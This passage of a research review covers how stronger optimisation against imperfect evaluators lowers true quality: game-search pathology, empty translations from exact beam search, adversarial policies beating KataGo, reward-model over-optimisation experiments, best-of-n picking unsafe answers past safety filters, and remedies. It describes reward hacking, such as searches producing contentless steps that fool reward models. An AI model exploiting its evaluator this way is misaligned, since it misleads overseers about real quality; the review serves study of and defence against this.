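The theorem about turning points does not carry over to tree search either. It depends on every candidate having a fixed rank in a fixed population, so that a larger n only favours higher ranks. In tree search, a larger budget also changes which candidates are generated. One early score can redirect the rest of the search, so the true score may rise and fall several times as the budget grows.

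The errors are also not independent. Answers that share an opening share the evaluator's errors about that opening. This can reduce selection for noise, because a thousand leaves of one branch provide far fewer than a thousand separate chances of a lucky error, but it also reduces useful variety. Monte Carlo tree search has an advantage here because it averages many evaluations of a branch. In the example with both variances equal to 1, averaging four evaluations with independent errors would cut the noise variance to a quarter and raise the share of the proxy score that reflects true quality from one half to four fifths. Averaging would not reduce an error that the evaluator makes every time.

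## Earlier evidence from game programs and machine translation

Decades before anyone combined search with large language models, researchers knew that a more thorough search could give worse results. Their experiments, from about 1980 to 2024, used board games and machine translation. Many of the systems are now obsolete, but the true score is available in these settings, from the result of the game or from comparison with a human translation.

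### Lookahead pathology

Chess programs traditionally used minimax search. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, applies an evaluator to the positions it reaches and works backwards. It gives each earlier position the highest value among the positions that can follow if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. Deeper search made chess programs stronger, and almost everyone assumed that it would do so in any game. Around 1980, D. F. Beal and Dana Nau independently discovered artificial games in which deeper search chose worse moves, an effect now called lookahead pathology.

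Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, analysed a game that Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. Each square of a board holds a 1 or a 0 at random. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. If it holds a 1, whoever moved last wins. The evaluator counts the 1s on the remaining board. Nau considered positions 15 moves from the end in which one move wins and the other loses. A program using this evaluator chose correctly 58.8% of the time when it looked one move ahead, 56.3% at five moves, and 50.1% at thirteen, which is no better than tossing a coin. It played perfectly only when its search came within a move of the end.

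The evaluator was much more accurate late in the game. With three moves left, a search one move ahead chose correctly 94.7% of the time. The deeper searches therefore made worse decisions even though they relied on better evaluations.

*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) explains how this can happen. Suppose an evaluator labels positions as won or lost and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. Take a lost position with two possible moves, both of which lose. Evaluating the position directly gives the wrong label 10% of the time. Looking one move ahead gives the wrong label if the evaluator misjudges either move, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. With 30 losing moves instead of two, the figure would be 96%. As in best-of-n, taking the maximum favours whatever the evaluator has overrated.

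Looking another move ahead can make search more or less accurate than not searching, depending on the opponent's replies. Suppose the opponent has two replies to each move. If both replies win for the opponent, the search misjudges a move only when it misjudges both replies, and its error in judging the current position falls to about 2%. If only one reply wins, the error is about 17%, which is still worse than not searching. Deeper search is therefore safer when neighbouring positions have similar values.

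*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) studied this similarity and two other conditions in simulated games. Pathology was more likely and more severe when there were many moves to choose from, when neighbouring positions differed in value, and when the evaluator was coarse (able to return only a few distinct scores). A coarse evaluator often gives several moves the same score, so the program has to choose among them arbitrarily.

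Chess mostly avoids this problem because a single move usually changes little, so strong positions tend to lead to other strong positions. Nau tested this explanation in 1982 by keeping Pearl's rules and evaluator but filling the board so that neighbouring positions had related strengths. With 14 moves left, the share of correct choices rose from 87.7% when the program looked one move ahead to 98.1% when it looked twelve ahead. Pearl suggested that sudden endings also help, because they give the search some exact values at shallow depths. Consistent errors may also do little harm, because if an evaluator misjudges all the positions it compares by a similar amount, their order stays the same.

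Real games are not entirely free of pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, the 2010 experiments found it in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in chess endgames, although deeper search was better overall. In a modified version of kalah, an African game of sowing seeds, pathology occurred throughout the game when players had enough moves available. It also appeared without an opponent, in 19.7% of positions in the 8-puzzle, where a single player slides numbered tiles into order. *Pathology in Single Agent Search* describes an earlier case in the same puzzle with a neural network as the evaluator, which is closer to the situation with language models.

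### When averaging misleads

Averaging in Monte Carlo tree search reduces random error but can introduce another error. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) demonstrated this in artificial games in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. In these games, a player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each other move loses the win with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. For each setting, they generated 500 games and ran the search for between 10 and 100,000 rounds. Their evaluators included simulated random play and scores drawn from those the chess program Stockfish gives to won and lost positions.

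When the critical rate was 1, meaning that each winning position had exactly one right move, large searches chose worse moves than small ones, regardless of the evaluator, the number of available moves or the amount of exploration. At 0.9, this decline appeared mainly when there were many available moves and the search explored widely. At 0.5, it almost disappeared. The researchers estimated that 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9.

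This happens because an average reflects how many positions in a branch are winning, whereas the value of a move depends on best play. Suppose every position offers two moves and the critical rate is 1. Two moves ahead, the player is winning in all the positions that follow the right first move and in half of those that follow the wrong one. Four moves ahead the shares are 75% and 62.5%, and six moves ahead they are 69% and 66%. A search that spreads its effort evenly over a deep tree therefore gives the two first moves nearly the same average, even if its evaluator is perfect.

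Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this must happen at a critical rate of 1 if the exploration constant is large enough. Their proof requires an unreasonably high value of about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 rounds, but much lower values often caused the problem in their experiments. They found few signs of it in Pearl's game, and they leave open whether it occurs in practical applications of Monte Carlo tree search.

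### Translations that were too short

In neural machine translation, a model assigns a probability to each possible translation of a sentence, and beam search looks for the most probable one, using the model's own probability as the evaluator. In older statistical systems, keeping more partial translations in the beam usually improved results, with diminishing returns.

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that this no longer held. They varied the beam size for eight language pairs and measured quality by BLEU, which scores a translation by how much of its wording matches a human reference. In almost all cases, quality peaked and then fell as the beam widened. The best beam size ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Quality fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. Dividing the model's score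 for each translation by its length helped somewhat and moved most of the peaks to beam sizes between 30 and 50, but quality still dropped beyond them.

Even a wide beam examines only a tiny fraction of the possible translations. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, therefore developed a search that is guaranteed to find the most probable one. Because adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, the search can discard any partial translation that is less probable than the best complete one found so far, along with all its continuations. They used this search to translate 2,169 English news sentences into German.

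| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model gave its highest score to the empty string for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Ordinary beam search had worked only because it failed to find these empty translations. A larger and better model still gave the highest score to the empty string for 25.8% of sentences.

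A hypothetical model shows how the bias towards short outputs arises. If it gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.6, the whole translation has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. If the model also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping before the first word, the empty string is more probable than that translation. Random sampling would almost never produce the empty string, because the rest of the probability is spread over many longer translations, but a search for the single most probable output will return it every time.

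Setting a minimum length did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. The search now returned the shortest outputs the rule allowed instead of the empty string.

They then tried to correct for length, using the roughly half of the test set for which the slower searches finished. A beam of 10 scored 37.0 there, and exact search without correction scored 27.2. Dividing the score by length raised exact search to 36.4, which removed the collapse but did not beat the beam. Forcing exact search to match the length of the beam's output gave 37.0, so finding more probable translations of the same length brought no improvement. Forcing it to match the human translation's length gave 37.9, but that gain came from information a translation system ordinarily does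 not have.

### Attacks on Go programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, had an evaluator that was neither crude nor obviously biased, unlike those in Pearl's game and the translation models. Like AlphaZero, it guides Monte Carlo tree search with a trained network. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

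The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into surrounding a small group of stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring, which the adversary then encircles and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table shows the adversary's results as KataGo searched more. A visit is one round of tree search.

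| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

More search improves KataGo's play, but very slowly. With 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

Wang and colleagues tested whether more search fixes the blind spot itself, using ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. These games were against an early version of the adversary. The final version had trained against deeper search, and its traps took longer to play out. When KataGo used ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after its last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in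 the earlier games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move. It still chose a losing move in all five, although drawing the positions from lost games selected for hard cases.

Extra search can therefore compensate for a blind spot if it reaches positions that the evaluator scores correctly, such as those just before the capture. Until then, most additional visits only repeat the same mistaken estimate. The search may also rarely examine the capture, because the network evaluates the ring as safe.

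Retraining the network has been only partly successful. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings, and the program learned to beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and one won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits. They also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer did not help either, as a retrained adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

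Each defence increased the compute needed for an attack, and search sometimes added real protection. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits, but even after further training it won only 4% at 4,096 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers cut the success rate of the known ring attack from 70.4% to 23.9%. This drop probably overstates the network's security, since Tseng and colleagues found that resisting a known attack is much easier than resisting a freshly trained one.

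### What carries over to language models

The conditions for lookahead pathology are common in language model search. Stahlberg and Byrne give 32,000 tokens as a typical vocabulary, so the number of possible continuations is enormous. A search program samples only a few at each step, and its designer chooses how many, but every extra candidate is another chance for the evaluator to overrate one. Scores for partial text are noisy and can be very coarse, as with the three labels used in *Tree of Thoughts*. Neighbouring outputs can also differ sharply in value. One wrong step can ruin a calculation, whereas changing a sentence in an essay usually matters little, so mathematics should be more prone to the pathology than writing. Researchers have since reported the same decline in tree searches over language model steps.

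The translation results apply less directly to current search methods. Most of these methods score sampled candidates with a separate evaluator, so they have no particular tendency to return an empty answer, and a reward model may even favour long answers. But a weak search can still hide a flaw in the evaluator, and correcting one known bias still does not make the score reliable in other respects.

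Language model search usually has no opponent steering it towards the evaluator's mistakes. The lack of an opponent matters because KataGo had been in public use since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. But selecting outputs by score favours overrated ones even without an opponent. When a learned evaluator also scores the finished output, extra search is less likely to expose a mistake than in Go, where the rules decide who won.

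## Experiments in which the true quality is known

To find the point at which more optimisation does harm, researchers need the true score of the selected outputs at every strength of optimisation. Human judgements are too expensive for this, because the effects are small and each measurement needs many labels. Most experiments therefore replace human judges with a large reward model, usually called the gold model. Researchers train a smaller reward model on the gold model's labels, select answers by the smaller model's scores, and then score the selected answers with the gold model. In other experiments the true score comes from a simulator or an answer key, and researchers may corrupt the evaluator on purpose.

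### The founding study

Gao and colleagues introduced this design for language models in 2022. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier work on following instructions. The generator, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments, wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as the better one. The researchers set aside a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They shifted all scores so that the generator's average score was 0.

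As n grew, the proxy score of the chosen answer kept rising, while its gold score rose and then fell. The curves became simple when the researchers plotted them against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n the gold score was

d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it was

d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α measures how fast the true score rises at first, and β measures how fast the gains shrink.

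Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with height β times that distance.

With best-of-n, the gold score declines slowly after its peak. For the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at 1.0 when d = 2 (4 nats, or n = 147). It is still 0.66 at 10 nats (n = 60,000), and would return to 0 only at 16 nats (about 24 million samples). Reinforcement learning can reach much larger KL divergences, because its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-n's grows only with the logarithm of n.

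Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. It was the best of several they tried, and it can't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

They also varied the other parts of the system:

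- **Size of the reward model.** Both constants for best-of-n changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, α stayed the same and β fell as the reward model grew, so larger reward models gave a higher and later peak.
- **Amount of data.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going over 2,000 comparisons four times barely helped: the test loss fell from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693. Using 8,000 different comparisons once brought it down to 0.655.
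- **Size of the generator.** A generator with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less from selection. The researchers had expected it to exploit the reward model sooner, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They tested only two sizes.
- **KL penalty.** In reinforcement learning, a penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training earlier, though the researchers suspected that other training settings could change this result.

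The formula for reinforcement learning can also be used to estimate how much fresh feedback would raise the gold score. Suppose developers divide the training into k stages, each covering a distance d/k, and train a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold score is k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)), which is β · d · log k higher than the single-stage score. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expected it to fail for very short stages.

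They also warned that their results did not cover the adversarial case, and that the formulas might no longer hold once models could manipulate their evaluators.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much less regular. The table shows which answers a reward model with 12 million parameters selected for one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

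| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer is a sponge, but the gold model, whose score the experiment treats as the true quality, scored the pothole higher. A person grading the answers would have seen the search pick the right answer at n = 10 and a wrong one at larger n.

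### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Some training methods, the best known of which is Direct Preference Optimization, do not use a separate reward model. They train the language model directly on the human comparisons, making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to the original model. The logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one serves as an implied reward.

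In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with three such methods. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven strengths of KL constraint. Their stand-in for the true score was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. With loose constraints, most models did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest hardly did so under one of the three methods. The generator's size therefore mattered, unlike in the 2022 experiments, probably because the same network was also the evaluator.

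Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the typical error of a parabola in KL divergence. Their best-of-n formula, a parabola in the square root of KL divergence (d), fitted about equally well. The results therefore support the view that quality rises to a single peak and then falls as d increases, but they don't favour either formula over the other.

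Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the data. Suppose the comparisons cover only answers A and B, and each wins once. A model then satisfies the training objective if it keeps A and B equally probable, whether it gives each a probability of one half or gives nearly all its probability to an answer C that nobody has judged. In a small artificial problem, all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data. Removing a separate reward model therefore does not remove the underlying problem that a limited set of comparisons provides little information about most possible answers.

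### How the amount of data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons helped, but no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model the true scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the evaluator learns from M comparisons and the KL divergence is at most K nats, the average gain in true score cannot exceed

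σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula uses the fact that the best of m normal draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average. A limit of K nats allows selection about as sharp as choosing the best of e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, so the data can help find the best of at most about 2pM answers. The lower of these two limits determines the possible gain. With 10,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the data limit is log 201, or 5.3 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 550. In practice p is unknown, so the formula shows how the limit grows with the data but not its value.

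An experiment with more recent models tested the dependence on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and the generator was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192 grew in line with √(log M). Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 0.42, and going from 6,000 to 60,000 raises it by 0.37, so each tenfold increase in data raises the peak score slightly less than the last.

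For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak, against 80.3% for √M. But plain log M accounted for 99.0%, so those results hardly distinguish it from √(log M). The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. When noise changed about a third of the labels, the fit fell to around 95% or 96%, below the range of 97% to 99% given in the abstract. Each fit used only ten trained models. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the gain may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

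The paper supports the earlier finding that the true score at first grows with the square root of KL, and it adds the missing law for how the amount of data matters. It also changes the practical advice, because the right KL limit grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, so a fixed limit is wrong in general. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with log n, so n can rise roughly in proportion to M, or somewhat more slowly. The theory does not explain why the true score falls. Its proof that large gains are achievable assumes an evaluator that makes ideal use of its data. Such an evaluator's scores are correct on average, so the true score levels off instead of declining.

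### Robots with faulty predictions

In robotics, researchers can control the evaluator's errors exactly. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the model proposed n short sequences of movements. The evaluator simulated five control steps of each sequence and scored them, weighting progress and safety equally. Safety included not touching obstacles or a simulated human hand. The arm carried out the highest-scoring movements, and the process repeated.

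The researchers gave the evaluator three faulty versions of the simulator. One added random errors, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The movements always took place in the accurate simulator. The table shows the results over 60 tasks with ten attempts each.

| Candidates and evaluator | Completed safely | Safety violations |
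|---|---|---|
| n = 1, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| n = 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| n = 75, position errors | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| n = 75, arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| n = 75, arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |

The three faulty evaluators together gave 47.0% safe completion and 9.1% violations. They kept about half of the possible improvement in safe completion but lost most of the possible improvement in safety. Choosing among 75 candidates was still better on average than not choosing.

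Results for some groups of tasks got worse at high n. In the hardest tasks near a simulated person, with the arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked this group after seeing the results because it showed the effect, and the fall in safe completion was six attempts out of 50. Safe completion still fell when they used 18 attempts per task, from 77% to 64%. But the proxy score also fell between n = 30 and n = 75, so this is not a clear case of over-optimisation.

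The easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks with position errors are a better example. Between n = 30 and n = 75, the proxy score rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the accurate score of the same movements fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217. Safe completions fell from 16 to 10 out of 50. The researchers also selected this group after seeing the results.

They also tested a strict safety rule, which discards every movement that the faulty simulator predicts to be unsafe and then takes the one with the best progress. On the same saved decisions, the rule chose movements that were actually unsafe 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. The comparison slightly favours 5 candidates, because the researchers left out 268 decisions where the rule found none of the 5 acceptable. Even so, a filter doesn't solve the problem, because a larger pool contains more dangerous movements that the simulator wrongly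 predicts to be safe.

### A safety filter followed by a reward model

Chatbot developers may use a similar arrangement, with one model to filter out harmful answers and another to choose among the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studied how the errors of the two models combine. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are harmful but pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. Best-of-100 would then return one of them 63% of the time, and best-of-500 99% of the time, even though the filter is wrong about very few answers.

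In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from benchmarks of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that remained. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark then labelled the chosen answer as safe or unsafe, and this label was treated as the true one. The share of chosen answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one answer per prompt to 13.4% with 256.

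With another reward model, Skywork, and the same answers and filter, the share fell to 6.8% instead. With either reward model, only unsafe answers passed the filter in 1.6% of cases. The remaining unsafe choices, 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, occurred when an unsafe answer beat the best safe one. The filter's error rate alone therefore doesn't show whether searching harder will make a system more dangerous. Developers need to test the filter and the reward model together, at the n they intend to use.

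The figures depend on the classifier's outputs, which can also be wrong. They also come from prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so they give little indication of how often ordinary users would see one.

### Tests of remedies

The mildest remedy is to follow the evaluator less strictly. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). If three answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and λ = 5, their chances are 57%, 35% and 8%. When λ = 0, every answer is equally likely to be picked, and when λ is very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson still picks the answer with the highest proxy score, but it sets the number of answers by drawing from a Poisson distribution and adding one. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence from the original model is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible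 for the same average proxy score. Its only setting is the average number of samples, and the true score still falls if this is too high.

Khalaf and colleagues, who proposed Best-of-Poisson, also developed HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing n, λ or the Poisson average. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, works out how the expected true score changes with the chosen parameter, and looks for the point where the slope is zero. This takes little computation and developers need to do it only once, but it requires true scores. They suggest getting these from a stronger model that would be too expensive to run on every answer.

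They first tested these methods on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with a proxy score that matched the true score except in the top 5% of answers, where they reversed the relationship. From about n = 50 onwards, soft best-of-n with the ideal λ achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. This comparison overstates the advantage of soft best-of-n, because finding the ideal λ requires the true scores, and a developer who had them could also have stopped best-of-n at its peak.

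Their second test followed the gold-model design, with small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Where the true score rose and then fell, HedgeTune found a setting near the peak. In some cases the proxy was so poor that the best choice was to ignore it. HedgeTune's search relies on the curve having a single turning point, which it does not always have, so it would be safer to calculate the whole curve and choose the setting at its maximum.

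In the robot experiments, soft selection at n = 75 raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too strong, and it reduced violations in both cases. With position errors, safe completion rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. The best λ was different in each case, and Khattar and colleagues chose it using the same tasks they report results on, so a developer who has to choose λ in advance should expect a smaller improvement. The 53.0% is higher than the 49.8% that ordinary best-of-n achieved with the accurate simulator. This gap is within sampling error, but it could be real, because even the accurate simulator looked only five steps ahead and so its highest-scoring movement was not always the best one for the whole task.

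Khattar and colleagues also tried adjusting the weights on safety and progress using accurate scores for some saved decisions. In the tasks near a person, soft selection with the original weights safely completed 34 of 50 attempts at n = 75, and the new weights raised this to 43. But across all the tasks kept for testing, the new weights helped only slightly when the arm was too strong, and they reduced safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% when the arm was too weak. With position errors, the adjustment set the weight on safety to zero, and violations rose.

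Across three benchmarks of mathematics and science questions and four reward models, the pessimistic sampling method of Huang and colleagues did better than best-of-n with 8,192 samples in eight of twelve comparisons. Only the difference on school mathematics with the weakest reward model was clearly larger than the margins of error. The method protects against a bad evaluator more than it improves results with a good one. It runs without true scores, but the researchers used them to choose how cautious it should be.

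The cautious method can also do worse than ordinary best-of-n. Wachi and colleagues applied a version of it after their safety filter. With Beaver, it kept the share of unsafe choices closer to the level of random selection among the answers that passed. With Skywork, which tended to rank safe answers higher, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n.

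Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. This multiplies the computation needed for training and scoring, but requires no true scores during the search. It works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If each model has an error variance of 1, half of it shared by all the models, averaging four models reduces the variance only to 0.625, and no number of models can bring it below 0.5. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) both found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, and the second concluded that they do not eliminate it.

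In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider training with an evaluator that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They prove that no method relying on the evaluator's feedback alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Suppose the evaluator accepts both A and B, but only one is correct. Its verdicts are the same whichever one that is, so any method that makes B less likely when B is wrong also makes B less likely when B is correct.

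The same argument applies to choosing among samples. Pessimism can work well if unusual high-scoring answers are suspect, and ensembles can work well if separately trained models err in different places. But only true scores can show whether these assumptions hold in a particular case. Moya and colleagues propose checking the correctness of some accepted answers and using the results to correct the training. In their language-model experiment, correctness fell while the evaluator's reward rose, and this correction reversed the fall.

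### How well the substitutes represent the truth

Using a gold model in place of human judges probably makes over-optimisation look milder than it is. If the gold and proxy models share a weakness, such as favouring confident or long answers, the experiment counts it as real quality. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason why their results might not transfer. Their proxies had the same architecture as the gold model and were trained on its labels. Their design also leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want. They cite an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

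Another simplification works in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues' gold model labelled every pair consistently, whereas real people disagree and make mistakes, so the proxies learned from cleaner data than developers usually have. Aouad and colleagues found that the peak score grew in much the same way with noisy labels, although their formula fitted less closely.

The best evidence that the decline is not an artefact of gold models is that it also occurs on tasks with an answer key. On school mathematics problems, for example, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-n with their weakest reward model did worse than a single sample. With their strongest reward models, best-of-n still did much better than a single sample at n = 8,192. This is consistent with the 2022 finding that larger reward models peak later, so a developer with a good evaluator may never reach the decline at a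 practical n.

The shape of the curves has therefore held up better than the particular numbers. The constants α and β are specific to one combination of generator, evaluator, data and prompts, so a developer would have to measure them again for a new system. The experiments with recent language models used generators of at most about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, and none of them tested the adversarial case that Gao and colleagues warned about. The experiments also cover only training and selection among independent samples. Gao and colleagues left beam search to future work, and Wachi and colleagues exclude tree search from their theory because its candidates depend on earlier scores.

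## Comparisons of tree search with independent sampling

Tree search is only worth its added complexity if it beats independently sampling additional complete answers with the same amount of compute. With learned evaluators, it has done so on short puzzles and at small compute budgets, but its advantage usually shrinks as the budget grows, and it can end up doing worse than independent sampling. Most of the evidence comes from models with about 7 billion parameters that seldom correct their own mistakes. Newer models explore and backtrack within a single long output, so an external search has less to add.

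### What a fair comparison holds equal

Two methods can generate the same number of tokens but differ in computation and running time. Suppose a solution has ten steps of 50 tokens each. Best-of-32 generates 16,000 tokens and calls an outcome reward model 32 times. A beam search that samples 32 candidates at each step also generates about 16,000 tokens, but it calls its evaluator 320 times. If the evaluator rereads the whole partial solution on each call, it reads 88,000 tokens instead of 16,000. Caching earlier computations can avoid most of this rereading, but the search must still wait for scores before each new step, whereas best-of-n can generate all its answers in parallel.

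Researchers sometimes match the number of finished answers instead. If the beam search keeps four of its 32 candidates at each step, it ends with four answers, so they would compare it with four independent samples, which require generating an eighth as much text.

Tuning also affects the comparison. Best-of-n has only n to adjust, whereas a tree search also needs a width, a depth and often an exploration constant. If researchers try many settings for their search and only one for best-of-n, the measured difference partly reflects the extra tuning. Both methods should use the same generator and evaluator, and the comparison should include majority voting because it needs no evaluator.

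Few papers report enough detail to check this. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues plotted published results on GSM8K and on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Searches based on MCTS outperformed the standard baselines and let small models rival larger ones. But the original papers used different computation budgets and often left out the computation used by the evaluator, so Wei and colleagues concluded that the results could no longer be put on a common scale of computation.

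### Early gains

Yao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 solved 74% of Game of 24 puzzles with tree search and 49% with 100 independent samples of step-by-step reasoning. Sampling was scored generously, since a puzzle counted as solved if any of the 100 answers was correct. The two methods generated similar amounts of text, though search cost $0.74 per puzzle and sampling $0.47. This remains one of the clearest wins for tree search, on a task where the first move often decides the outcome and a model can judge fairly well whether the three remaining numbers can still make 24.

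Feng and colleagues' TS-LLM, which uses a trained value model, also substantially outperformed standard ways of generating answers when it ran 5 to 15 rounds of search and used around 500 tokens, according to *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026). The paper then tests TS-LLM with larger budgets.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared best-of-n with beam search at different compute budgets in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They tested one of Google's PaLM 2 models on MATH and guided both methods with the same process reward model. Beam search did much better at small budgets but often did worse than best-of-n at large ones. Some solutions returned by the larger searches ended in repetitive steps with no content, and others were only one or two steps long, so the search was evidently exploiting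 the reward model.

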